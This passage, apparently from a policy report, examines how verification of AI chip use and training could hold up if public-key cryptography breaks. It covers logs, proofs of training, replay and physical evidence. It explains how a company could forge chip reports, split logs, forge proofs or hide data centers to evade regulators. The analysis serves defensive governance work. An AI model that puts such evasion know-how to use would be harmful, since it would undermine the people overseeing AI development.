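| Did the log's operator issue this tree head? | The operator's signature | Fails |
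| Did the chip make this report, and is it true? | The chip's own key and firmware | Fails if either relies on RSA or elliptic curves |

**Order and integrity** depend on a collision-resistant hash function, because the company writes its own records. If it could create two reports with the same hash, it could log one and later show the other. SHA-256 is still adequate, and SHA-384 would lengthen each inclusion proof from 640 bytes to 960. The designer has to choose at the start because a Certificate Transparency log can't change its hash function later.

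The hash function protects the log only if an independent party holds an earlier root. If the regulator relies on the company for a signed copy of that root, the company can rewrite the whole log, compute a new root, and forge the signature on it.

The log's proof of who issued the tree head fails completely, because the 2013 design allows operators to sign only with P-256 or RSA. Suppose an industry body runs the log, and an inspector visits a data center where the company controls the network. If the company has recovered the operator's private key, it can build a second tree that records 300 hours of use for chip 4417 instead of 700, sign the root, and show the inspector a valid inclusion proof for the false record.

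An inspector who already holds yesterday's genuine root is much harder to deceive. The company would need to supply a consistency proof from that root, so its second tree would have to contain every record up to yesterday unchanged, and the company could falsify only later records.

A company with the operator's key could also forge a receipt for a report it never submitted. In Certificate Transparency, a receipt is the log's signed promise to add a certificate within a fixed time. The regulator can catch a forged receipt by asking for an inclusion proof, but if the operator has 24 hours to add an entry and may serve a tree head up to 24 hours old, the regulator may have to wait two days before a missing entry proves anything.

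Whether an entry is true depends on the chip. If the company forges chip 4417's report before submitting it, the log will preserve the forgery. *AMORT-V1* (Das, Agendia and colleagues, 2026), which presents a post-quantum log for industrial controllers, makes the related point that a log shows that a record is part of a committed history but not which device produced it.

A log of forged reports still has some use, because the company has to commit to its figures before it knows what other evidence the regulator will obtain. Suppose it reported 300 hours in March, and in June the regulator obtains the site's power records, which suggest 700. The company can't change the March report to match.

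### How verifiers notice a split history

In a split history, different verifiers see different versions of the same log. For example, one government sees a tree in which chip 4417 ran for 700 hours, and another sees a tree in which it ran for 300. Each tree is internally consistent, so neither government can detect the split alone.

The two governments can detect that they were shown different histories by comparing roots. If both have a tree head for 5 million entries and the roots differ, there are two histories. If one has a head for 5 million entries and the other for 6 million, they can ask for a consistency proof between the two. No valid proof exists if any of the first 5 million entries differ. No later entry can reconcile the two trees, so after the split a cheater has to keep the governments from ever comparing tree heads.

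Normally, only the operator can split a log, because only the operator can sign tree heads. After a public-key break, anyone who recovers the operator's signing key and controls what a verifier receives can also split the log.

Comparing roots has proved hard to arrange on the web. The 2013 design said that verifiers could efficiently detect a split by comparing roots and consistency proofs. The revised version tells users to treat each log as a trusted third party, because methods of comparison were still in development. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, 2015) proposed one set of methods. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018), a draft that expired without becoming a standard, described three more. In two, browsers use the websites they visit to pass on the log data they have collected, and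 in the third they send it directly to a trusted auditor.

Much of the difficulty is privacy, since a browser that looks up a certificate reveals which site its user visited. Chip governance would be easier in this respect because it might have a few dozen verifiers instead of billions of browsers, and a single root reveals nothing useful about what any chip did.

### Why conflicting tree heads no longer prove who cheated

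In Certificate Transparency, two conflicting tree heads with valid signatures prove that the log operator cheated. Laurie and colleagues write in the revised version that the signatures prevent the operator from denying the misbehavior.

After a break, the same two tree heads have at least three possible explanations: the operator signed both, a chip owner forged one to deceive an inspector, or someone else, perhaps a company that wants the regulator to abandon the log, forged one to frame the operator. A guilty operator would blame a forger, and the signatures couldn't show whether that was true.

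If nine verifiers stored the same root on March 31 and a tenth has a different one, the nine matching copies probably show the operator's real log, but they don't show whether the operator, a forger or the tenth verifier produced the different root. A regime that automatically punished an operator for conflicting heads would therefore need to drop that rule once signatures became forgeable, or any forger could trigger the penalty.

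### Keeping the surviving part

Verifiers have to do more work to keep the protection that hashes still offer:

1. Store each root, with its date and number of entries, on a system that neither the log's operator nor the chips' owner controls.
2. Ask for a consistency proof from the last stored root before accepting a new one, even if the new tree head has a valid signature.
3. Compare roots with other verifiers over a channel that a public-key break doesn't affect. A SHA-256 root is 64 characters long in its usual written form, so two officials could read it to each other at a meeting.
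4. Publish the roots in many places, including some in print, so that nobody can replace every copy.
5. Keep a copy of the entries. A root can expose a deleted record but can't restore it. At 200 bytes each, a million reports a day come to about 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on a laptop.

A forger can rewrite at most a day of records if the verifier stores a root every day, but up to three months of records if it stores one every quarter. The verifier also has to start storing roots before the break, because a root first obtained afterwards protects only later records. A root stored before the break also makes it harder to backdate a record.

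### Proposals to log AI compute use

Baker and colleagues describe two ways to collect records of what AI chips do. In the first, security features built into the chips log traces of the chips' activity for confidential analysis. In the second, separate devices called network taps, which all sides have vetted, intercept the data that chips exchange and check it against the work the owner declared. On-chip logging gives the most detailed view, but owners might have to replace chips whose security isn't good enough. Some kinds of tap could be added to existing chips, but the strongest need new hardware around the chip.

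For a public-key break, taps have an advantage. Their entries depend on the tap's own key, so a tap with a post-quantum key could supply reliable records even if the chips beside it could not. (It would need quantum-safe firmware checks as well.)

Companies won't want competitors or foreign governments to read these records. They could put only hashes in a shared log and keep the records themselves, which might include training transcripts, until an inspector asks for them. But anyone could guess a short record by hashing "chip 4417 ran for 1 hour", "2 hours" and so on until one matched the log. To prevent this, the company should add a random 256-bit value to each record before hashing it, and reveal that value to the inspector along with the record.

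The regulator must also be able to tell when a report is missing. An inclusion proof covers only the reports that someone logged, so a company could leave out the incriminating ones. Numbering each chip's reports helps, because a gap in the numbers reveals an omission. Das and colleagues found that numbering wasn't enough in an early version of their design. The operator could drop a device's third report, add another entry, and still claim that the log held reports 1 to 5. They fixed this by giving each device a separate root over its own reports. Only someone who has those reports can check that root, which is another reason for the regulator to collect its own copies. If the company can forge chip 4417's reports, though, it can fill any gap with a false one.

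### Post-quantum logs and Merkle Tree Certificates

An operator can repair the authorship of tree heads by signing them with a post-quantum algorithm, as Das and colleagues do with ML-DSA or SLH-DSA. The long signatures hardly matter, because one covers many entries. If each of a million daily reports carried the smallest ML-DSA signature, the signatures alone would take up 2.4 gigabytes a day. Signing one tree head an hour takes 58 kilobytes. (The individual reports then need some cheaper form of authentication, as in checkpointed attestation.)

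Under the revised Certificate Transparency design, an operator who wants to change an existing log's algorithms has to freeze that log, publish a final tree head and start a new log. The operator can then destroy the old private key, but after a public-key break an adversary could recompute it. Verifiers therefore need to store the final tree head and reject any later one from the old log. A chip log could carry its history forward by making the old log's final root the first entry in the new one.

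The largest effort to build post-quantum logs is for the web. A website's certificate chain contains several signatures, and replacing each with an ML-DSA signature would push the opening exchange between browser and website past 10 kilobytes. According to Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026), that would break about 5% of connections.

Merkle Tree Certificates avoid most of this by merging the certificate with the log. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) explains that the certificate authority checks who controls a domain and records the domain's public key in its log. The authority and another trusted party sign a checkpoint of the log. The website's certificate then needs only a short proof that its record is in the tree.

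The IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) also defines a smaller form of certificate with no signatures. It works only for certificates that are not brand new and only in up-to-date browsers, because the browser must already have received the tree's root separately. Ristić (2026), in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, expects websites to get a "slow" certificate immediately and a "fast" one typically a couple of hours later.

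The standard is still a draft, with the latest version dated November 1, 2026, but companies are already preparing to use it. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue these certificates by the end of March 2027, though it needs approval before Chrome will trust them. Ivezic (2026) reports in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* that Apple will require three cosignatures. If each cosigner checks that the log is consistent before signing, a single dishonest operator can't show different versions of the log to different people.

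As a stopgap, Chrome also plans to stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use P-256, starting on March 15, 2027 (Google, *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention the keys that sign tree heads, many of which use the same curve. Hurst's *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026) takes Chrome's decision as support for Valsorda's suspicion about 256-bit curves. About two-thirds of the affected certificates come from Google's own authority, so the company is accepting a considerable burden.

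Hurst used the public logs to work out that the change affects about 23% of unexpired certificates. A regulator with a complete log of chip reports could similarly count and identify the records that relied on a weakened algorithm.

Chip makers could use the same format for device identities. Nvidia could put the post-quantum public keys of a million chips into one hash tree and give each chip a 640-byte proof, about a quarter of the size of the smallest ML-DSA signature. A regulator that had received the tree's root from Nvidia in person could check any chip's certificate using only a hash function. The chip would still need its post-quantum private key to sign its reports.

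## Cryptographic proofs about AI training

A proof of training is meant to show mathematically that a company's account of a training run is true, whereas a log can only preserve the account. The company first publishes short values, such as hashes, that commit it to a specific model and dataset without revealing either. It then produces a file showing that a stated procedure, run on the committed data, gives the committed model. For example, a company might prove that it used 4 × 10^25 operations and a dataset without virology papers. A regulator could check the proof on a laptop without seeing the model or the data.

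Unlike attestation, such a proof doesn't need a signature from the company's chips. It could still fail if public-key cryptography breaks, depending mainly on how the company makes its commitments.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) sets out the properties these proofs need. Soundness means a dishonest prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. The proof should also be succinct, meaning that checking it is much quicker than redoing the original computation. In most practical systems, soundness holds only if the prover can't solve certain hard problems, and a public-key break may make those problems easy.

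### One secret behind many proofs

A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a short proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover. The prover turns the computation being proved into equations between polynomials (expressions such as 3x + 1). Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at a million points at most, so a false equation will almost certainly fail at a point picked at random from 2^255 possibilities. This works only if the prover commits to its polynomials before learning the point and can't change them afterwards.

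KZG commitments, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, depend on a secret number s. The people who set up the system pick s, publish the elliptic-curve points G, sG, s²G and so on, and delete s. A prover can combine these points to commit to a polynomial's value at s without knowing s. For the polynomial 3x + 1, an example also used in NCC Group's *Security considerations of zk snark parameter multi party computation*, the commitment is 3(sG) + G.

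Suppose the prover claims that this polynomial equals 7 when x is 2. Subtracting 7 leaves 3x − 6, which equals 3(x − 2), so the prover sends a commitment to the quotient, 3. The verifier then confirms that the multiplication holds at s using a pairing, an operation on certain elliptic curves that can check a product of hidden numbers. If the prover falsely claims that the value is 10, dividing 3x − 9 by x − 2 leaves a remainder, so the prover has no valid quotient to send.

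A prover who knows s needs the multiplication to work only at that one point. If s is 5, the polynomial's value there is 16. The prover can then pass the check with the false claim by using 2, because 2 × (5 − 2) and 16 − 10 both equal 6.

Finding s from G and sG is the discrete logarithm problem, whose difficulty also protects elliptic-curve private keys. Anyone who solves it can forge proofs of false statements in every system that uses the same setup.

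Groth16, a 2016 design whose proofs are only 128 bytes long, has a similar weakness. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* explains that Groth16's setup also relies on secret numbers, which many people usually generate together in a ceremony. The combined secret stays unknown if at least one participant deletes their contribution. But after a public-key break, an adversary can compute it from the published points even if every participant deleted theirs. Each new computation needs its own second phase of the ceremony, but many computations can share the first, so recovering the secret from a shared first phase may compromise many kinds of proof.

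Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, call this an on-setup attack. A quantum computer does the hard step once, and ordinary computers can then forge proofs indefinitely. Breaking BLS12-381, a common curve for pairings, would require a somewhat larger quantum computer than breaking Bitcoin's curve, but Babbush and colleagues still expect the first machines that can break elliptic curves to be able to break it.

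Forged proofs have already passed real checks, though not because anyone broke the cryptography. zkSecurity describes two cases in which a blockchain application's developers skipped the last step of the Groth16 setup. In one, well-meaning hackers removed about $1.4 million before thieves could. In the other, an attacker emptied a pool worth about $5,000.

People at least notice a theft once the pool of funds is empty, but a regulator who accepted a forged training proof might never find out, because a zero-knowledge proof hides the data that would expose the forgery.

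### Old proofs keep their secrets

A public-key break doesn't necessarily reveal what a proof was hiding. In a Pedersen commitment, the prover hides a number m by picking a random number r and publishing mG + rH, where G and H are public points. Suppose H is 3G, but nobody knows this. Committing to 4 with r = 2 gives 10G, and so does committing to 1 with r = 3. Every m fits the published point for some r, so even unlimited computing power can't show which one the prover chose. But a prover who learns that H is 3G can commit to 4 and later claim to have committed to 1.

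Some proof systems, including Groth16, have unconditional zero knowledge but not unconditional soundness. A company's old proofs from such a system could keep its model weights secret forever, but they would lose their value as evidence unless someone could show that the company made them before the break. Other schemes have the opposite weakness. Babbush and colleagues note that a quantum attack on ElGamal commitments exposes the hidden value.

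### Proofs built from hash functions

A STARK (scalable transparent argument of knowledge) uses Merkle trees for its commitments. The prover evaluates each polynomial at millions of points, puts the values in a tree and publishes the root. The verifier asks for values at random positions, and further tests show that nearly all the values come from a polynomial of low degree. The setup has no secret for an attacker to recover, and the commitments stay binding as long as nobody can find collisions in the hash function.

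The main drawback is proof size, because each value comes with a path through the tree. In a tree of 16 million values, a path takes 24 fingerprints of 32 bytes, or 768 bytes, so 100 paths take about 77 kilobytes. That is 600 times the size of a Groth16 proof. The size matters on a blockchain, where users pay for every byte, but hardly at all to a regulator who receives a few proofs a month. STARK provers need a lot of memory, but they aren't necessarily slower, since hashing takes little computation compared with elliptic-curve arithmetic.

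Lattice-based commitments are another option. According to a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs*, nearly every post-quantum SNARK now in production uses hashes, but lattices can make proofs smaller and faster to produce. LayerZero (2026) says its lattice scheme, Akita, gives proofs two to eight times smaller than other post-quantum schemes. Both companies have a commercial interest in the technology. Anthropic's doubts about the long-term security of lattice mathematics are also a reason to prefer hashes for evidence that must last. Still, repairing a proof system can be simple. In a16z crypto's Jolt, only the commitment scheme, Dory, used elliptic curves, so the developers could replace it and keep the rest.

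Hash-based proofs still depend on the verifier's choices being unpredictable, but a proof that anyone can check later has no live verifier to make them. Designers therefore use the Fiat-Shamir method, in which the prover hashes everything it has sent so far and treats the result as the next random choice. A dishonest prover can keep altering a false proof until the hash picks positions to check that happen to pass. If each attempt has a 1 in 2^100 chance of passing, an ordinary computer needs about 2^100 attempts. A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm needs only about 2^50 steps, which would take 13 days at a billion steps a second. Reducing the chance to 1 in 2^256 raises the number of quantum steps to 2^128 but makes the proof larger.

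The mathematical guarantees also weaken when an adversary can evaluate the hash function on many inputs in superposition. How much weaker they become depends on the system, especially if its proofs have many rounds. A regulator can avoid the Fiat-Shamir step by picking the positions in a live exchange, but the result is not a transferable proof.

A proof system's name doesn't always indicate what it relies on. *A Survey of Multivariate Polynomial Commitment Schemes* (Nam, 2023) describes Orion, which uses hash functions, and Orion+, which adds another kind of SNARK whose assumptions must be checked separately. Developers also often wrap a hash-based proof in a Groth16 proof to reduce its size, as zkSecurity explains. The verifier then checks only the Groth16 proof, which an adversary with the setup secret can forge.

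Babbush and colleagues at Google published a proof that they had an efficient circuit for attacking elliptic curves, without revealing the circuit. They made the proof with SP1 and wrapped it in Groth16. Groth16 itself relies on an elliptic curve, so their evidence depended on the kind of cryptography the circuit attacks. Software bugs were a more immediate problem. According to *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, the security company Trail of Bits used them to forge a proof that Google's original verifier accepted.

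### The main training-proof systems

Training is harder to prove than a single answer from a model, because it takes many steps and each depends on the last. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) tests Kaizen, the best-known system for proving neural network training, on an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Proving one training step took 22 minutes in the preprint and about 15 in the published version. The proof stays the same size however many steps it covers.

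According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a company using ZkAudit first proves that it trained its committed model on the committed data, and auditors can later ask for proofs of other facts about either. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) saves work by proving changes to only a small set of added parameters. In the method from Liang and colleagues, the company commits to a finished language model, the auditor then picks test texts, and the company proves how well the model predicts them, without proving anything about the training.

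| System | Model tested | Prover time | Proof size | Time to verify | Commitments | After a public-key break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | 15 minutes per step | 1.6 MB | 0.13 s | "Aggregatable"; basis needs checking | Fails outright if they use elliptic curves |
| ZkAudit | Image classifier, 3.5 million parameters | 5.5 minutes per step | 9 KB | 0.006 s | Very likely elliptic curves | Very likely fails outright |
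| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Language model with small added components | 17 s per step | 4.1 MB | 0.18 s | Elliptic curves or hashes, depending on the version | Only a fully hash-based version survives |
| zkLLMPoT | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 s per evaluation | 17 to 20 MiB | Under 0.5 s | Pedersen, on BLS12-381 | Fails outright |

The verdict on Kaizen is conditional because "aggregatable" describes what its commitments can do, not the problem their security relies on. Kaizen's proof size doesn't settle the matter either, since zkLLMPoT's proofs are larger and still use elliptic curves. ZkAudit comes from the group behind ZKML, an earlier system that used software called halo2, whose usual commitments rely on elliptic curves. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* combines an elliptic-curve operation and a hash-based test in one category of its prover-time breakdown,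 so the verdict on it depends on which version a company uses.

zkLLMPoT's dependence is explicit. Its formula for the chance of a successful lie includes the chance that the prover can solve the discrete logarithm problem. After a break, a company could commit to one model, wait for the auditor's test texts, and then open the commitment as another model that it had trained on those texts. The quoted times also come from separate measurements of the main operations on synthetic data, and they exclude the two to three minutes needed to commit to the weights.

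*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reported much faster proofs than Kaizen's, at under a second per training step for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters. zkDL probably fails outright too, because zkLLM, a later system with the same lead author, uses BLS12-381.

None of these systems is close to proving a frontier training run. Kaizen takes 15 minutes to prove each step, so proving a million steps would take 28 years, even for a model about 40,000 times smaller than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) look for ways to avoid proving every step. Ansari ranks proofs of training among the least mature governance mechanisms.

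### A hash-based design for frontier models

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed checking random samples of a run instead of proving all of it:

1. Before training, the company publishes a hash that fixes the model's design, its starting weights and the dataset.
2. During training, the chips hash intermediate results at every step, and the company publishes the roots in a hash chain. A separate device hashes the traffic between servers.
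3. The auditor signs the end of the chain, then picks steps and values at random.
4. The company reruns those steps and produces a STARK showing that the values match the earlier hashes and that the arithmetic is right.

If at least 1% of the values in a result are wrong, a sample of 4,605 misses all of them with a probability of about 10^-20. The combined proof would be about 200 kilobytes.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips' arithmetic exactly repeatable. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the answer. Baker and colleagues had cited an estimate that proving training would multiply its cost by about 500,000, or $50 trillion for the same run.

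The low figure is an estimate for a design that nobody has built. Thirteen problems remain open, and the design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. According to the paper, nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the step that works out how to adjust the weights, for a model with a million parameters. Kaizen did this for a model with 10 million parameters, so the claim presumably refers to proofs of the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs use. Earlier systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, which means they prove a slightly different calculation.

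The STARK itself would survive a public-key break, as long as nobody wraps it in Groth16. It relies partly on Poseidon, a hash function designed to need little computation inside proofs. Checking a path through 30 levels of a Merkle tree takes about 1,500 basic equations with Poseidon, while hashing a single block with SHA-256 takes 7,500. But Poseidon is newer, and cryptographers have studied it much less than SHA-256.

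The device that watches the network is a weaker point. Without it, a company could publish consistent hashes for a run that never took place. The paper offers two versions of the device: a tap that the auditor owns and installs, and a network card in the company's servers that attests with its own identity key. The tap still works if public-key cryptography breaks, provided the auditor collects the tap's hashes directly and the tap's firmware is safe. The network card fails in part if its key or firmware check uses RSA or an elliptic curve. The proof would still show that the arithmetic was right, but not that it matched real traffic. As with other logs, the auditor should keep its own copy of the chain's final hash.

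### Replaying parts of a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed checking training by repeating parts of it. At random moments, a chip's firmware copies the model weights in its memory to the owner's storage and records a hash of them on the chip. The company keeps a transcript of the training settings, the data in order and regular copies of the whole model, and gives the verifier hashes of these. If the verifier finds a recorded hash on a chip, the company must produce the matching weights and the transcript of the training that produced them.

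The check runs on a trusted cluster, a set of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connections. The verifier picks pairs of consecutive copies, reruns the training between them, and tests whether the result is close to the second copy. The match doesn't have to be exact, so the chips need no special arithmetic. But the outcome convinces only people who trust the cluster, and is less certain than a sound proof. Researchers have fooled earlier replay methods with false transcripts, and Shavit leaves a provably secure method as an open problem.

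A public-key break doesn't affect the replay, because the commitments are hashes. But linking the recorded hash to the chip's memory still requires an authenticated chip. In one version, the chip signs each hash and sends it to a server, so anyone who recovered the chip's private key could forge the record. In the other, the chip stores the hashes in memory that only its firmware can write to, and an inspector reads them in person. This version needs no signature from the chip, but it still fails if the chip accepts forged firmware, which could skip the snapshots or record false ones.

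Reading the hashes in person is practical for large training runs. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. Shavit calculates that inspecting about 60 chips a year gives a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 10^26 operations. For a run the size of GPT-3, which used about 400 times less computing, the same chance requires inspecting about 24,000 a year.

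A proof of training can't show that a company did no other training. A company with 100,000 chips could perfectly prove how it trained one model on 60,000 of them while using the other 40,000 to train a model it never declared. Shavit makes the same point about companies that publish hashes of their training transcripts. Shavit's scheme checks for hidden runs using a register of who owns each chip and random inspections, but this evidence covers only the chips that the verifier can monitor.

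## Governance mechanisms that need no cryptography

Physical and administrative evidence can help a verifier find chips it doesn't know about, and much of this evidence doesn't depend on cryptographic keys. For example, an inspector can count the chips in a building even if the owner can forge every chip's signature.

Ansari sorts 20 governance mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates each as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D or speculative. Nine get the top rating in at least one form, and none of the nine relies on a key inside a chip. On-chip meters and off-switches, which usually do, still require R&D. The mechanisms below rest on physical or administrative evidence:

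| Mechanism | Core evidence | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Chips, serial numbers and cables that an inspector sees | Currently deployable |
| Power and heat monitoring | Metered electricity, infrared images | Currently deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI work |
| Trade data and chip registries | Customs declarations, ownership records | Trade analysis currently deployable; registries near-term |
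| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours sold to each customer | Currently deployable |
| Customer checks | Identity, ownership and stated purpose | Near-term |
| Control of chipmaking equipment | Machines and factories | Monitoring and restrictions currently deployable; full production controls near-term |
| Limits on wiring between chips | Physical connections | External limits near-term; limits built into chips speculative |

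### Inspections and chip counts

On the day of a visit, inspectors can count the chips in a building, record their serial numbers, and trace the cables between them. They can then confirm a company's declared inventory, or that a pod with limited wiring still has only the connections its designers intended. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that countries could begin inspections immediately if they granted each other access. Between visits, security cameras would show whether anyone had moved chips in or out.

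A full count has little error but takes a long time. An inspector who checked one eight-chip server every two minutes would need about ten working weeks to check 100,000 chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that inspectors couldn't check every chip in the world frequently. It describes three practical uses for inspections: an initial check of all the hardware at a site, repeat checks of small parts of it after maintenance or on demand, and random sampling.

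Inspectors can also miss a hidden room. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, checks building designs for hidden rooms and piping, partly by visiting during construction. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centers.

Governments may worry about what else inspectors would see. Harack and colleagues think this problem is smaller for data centers than for the missile bases that the United States and the Soviet Union opened to each other's inspectors under a 1987 treaty. Someone walking through a data center mostly sees the layout, hardware and connections they came to check. Keeping AI chips away from sensitive military equipment would make access easier to negotiate.

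### From megawatts to chips

A billing meter typically records a site's electricity use to within about 1%. Converting that figure into a number of chips is much less precise. Suppose a data center averages 14 megawatts over a month, and the regulator knows that it uses H100s. The conversion depends on two assumptions:

- **Power per chip.** Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 per chip. Switches and storage might raise that to 1.4. Few chips run at full power all month, so the average could be as low as 0.9.
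- **Cooling and other overhead.** This might add 10% at an efficient site and 40% at an inefficient one.

Each chip accounts for 1.96 kilowatts (1.4 × 1.4) with the higher figures and 0.99 kilowatts (0.9 × 1.1) with the lower ones, so the same meter reading could mean that the site is running about 7,100 chips or about 14,100. A 1% error in the meter would change the estimate by 140 chips at most.

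A second meter on the supply to the servers would remove the uncertainty about cooling. If it read 11.5 megawatts, the range would narrow to between 8,200 and 12,800 chips. The building could still hold more than 12,800, because a chip that is switched off uses no power. Chips that draw less power are usually doing less work, so a meter is a better guide to how much computing a site did than to how many chips it has.

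It is harder to tell from a power meter whether a site is doing AI work at all. Data centers use power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misidentify other work as AI training.

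Small training runs are easy to miss in electricity records. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. Many ordinary businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations use a similar amount. An owner who generates electricity on site can avoid the utility's meter.

### Satellite and infrared images

Satellites can help find undeclared sites, and the most useful sign is cooling equipment. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts and could fit in a 2,000-square-meter building, but it would have rows of cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings below about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so one on a small building stands out.

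In one test, a program that searched satellite images for data centers found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The sample was small and came from a single project, and intelligence agencies may do better, but smaller data centers do have fewer visible signs. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

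An owner can also hide a large site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater center could support a training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, though only under demanding conditions. Its heat would probably reveal it only in very shallow or calm water. It would be easier to detect during construction, because few companies make suitable pressure vessels and few ships can lay the power cables. Underground centers would be easier to maintain and perhaps easier to detect once built, but their builders could disguise the construction as mining or civil engineering.

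### Records of chips, machines and customers

Trade data can show where chips may be going. Ansari describes research that used customs records to look for countries that traders route restricted chips through. A sudden rise in a small country's chip imports, followed by exports to a restricted neighbor, would justify an investigation. It wouldn't show how many AI chips had moved, since the customs category for integrated circuits also includes cheap chips, and AI chips often travel inside servers, which have a different code. The declarations could also be false, since the traders write them.

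Production and sales records give a rough upper limit on the number of hidden chips. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings, though it was looking only for large sites. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten training runs of 100,000 chips each.

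Chipmaking equipment is easier to track than chips because there is much less of it. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, and in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below the 14-nanometer generation. Nobody can yet build a covert factory for frontier AI chips. Controls on machines and factories can therefore limit the supply of new chips, but they have no effect on chips already sold. These controls depend on the industry's concentration, which Ansari expects to erode sometime between about 2032 and 2036.

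Cloud providers already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long. A regulator could add up these chip-hours to find customers approaching a training threshold. But the records don't cover companies that own their chips, and a customer can split its work among providers. Ansari cites a calculation that BLOOM's training, which took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could have appeared as 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each. Customer checks can reveal that several accounts belong to the same company if the providers share what they learn.

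### Getting the evidence to the regulator

A public-key break could still let a company falsify this evidence on its way to the regulator. Suppose the meter at the 14-megawatt site signs its readings with an elliptic-curve key and sends them over the company's network. If the company recovers the key, it can sign a false reading of 6 megawatts and send that instead. An encrypted connection wouldn't prevent this if it relied on the same kind of cryptography.

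An inspector could instead read the meter on site and carry the figures away. If the meter stored hourly readings, one visit could cover a month, and numbered seals on the case would show whether anyone had opened it. A forged firmware update could still arrive over the network without disturbing a seal, so the simplest safeguard is a meter that accepts no remote updates. Baker and colleagues similarly propose tamper-evident cameras that inspectors would check in person, as the IAEA does with its own.

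Collecting data by hand is slower, so with monthly visits a violation could go unnoticed for a month. If that is too long, the regulator could post inspectors at the largest sites, or get readings from a utility whose meter and communications the data center's operator cannot access.

Administrative records can also depend on public-key cryptography. A customs office may accept digitally signed declarations, and a cloud provider may send its billing data over an ordinary encrypted connection. If that cryptography broke, officials could compare the exporting country's customs figures with the importing country's, and collect billing records from the provider in person.

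### What physical evidence can miss and what it can catch

These methods reveal buildings, equipment and quantities, but very little about what a computation does. Software that combines power readings with data on network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where the cloud provider cooperated. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

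Most of the methods also need someone's permission, with satellites as the main exception. Inspectors have to be let into the building, utilities have to agree to share their records, and a country can refuse to let surveillance aircraft fly over it.

Distributed training weakens any method that relies on finding large sites. Companies have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one such run, INTELLECT-1, the sites synchronized only once every 38 minutes. If this approach works for frontier models, an owner could spread training across many sites, each too small to stand out in satellite images. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centers.

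Even so, power records can expose forged reports from chips that have left a site, just as they can expose reports from invented chips. Suppose a company registers 5,000 H100s at a building in Malaysia, smuggles them abroad, and leaves behind a server that sends forged reports showing them running at heavy load all month. Even on the lower assumptions above, that load would draw about 5 megawatts, but the utility's records show 1 megawatt.

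The company could run heaters to make up for the missing power use. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, this would cost about $2.8 million a year, compared with $150 million for the chips at $30,000 each. It could also forge reports that the chips were switched off. But a visiting inspector would find the heaters or the empty racks.

### How much weight the evidence can bear

Ansari thinks inspections, power monitoring, chip registries and control of chipmaking equipment suit an international treaty well, partly because they resemble the IAEA's methods. Cloud records suit domestic regulation much better than a treaty, because a regulator can't compel foreign providers to hand them over.

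Baker and colleagues are more skeptical. They class satellite images, financial audits, information from suppliers, cameras and searches for undeclared clusters as supplementary, because they are too narrow or an owner could evade them even if they were done well. They give a main role to power sensors inside data centers and to inspections that follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. But someone still has to develop suitable sensors and work out how much power a declared job should use.

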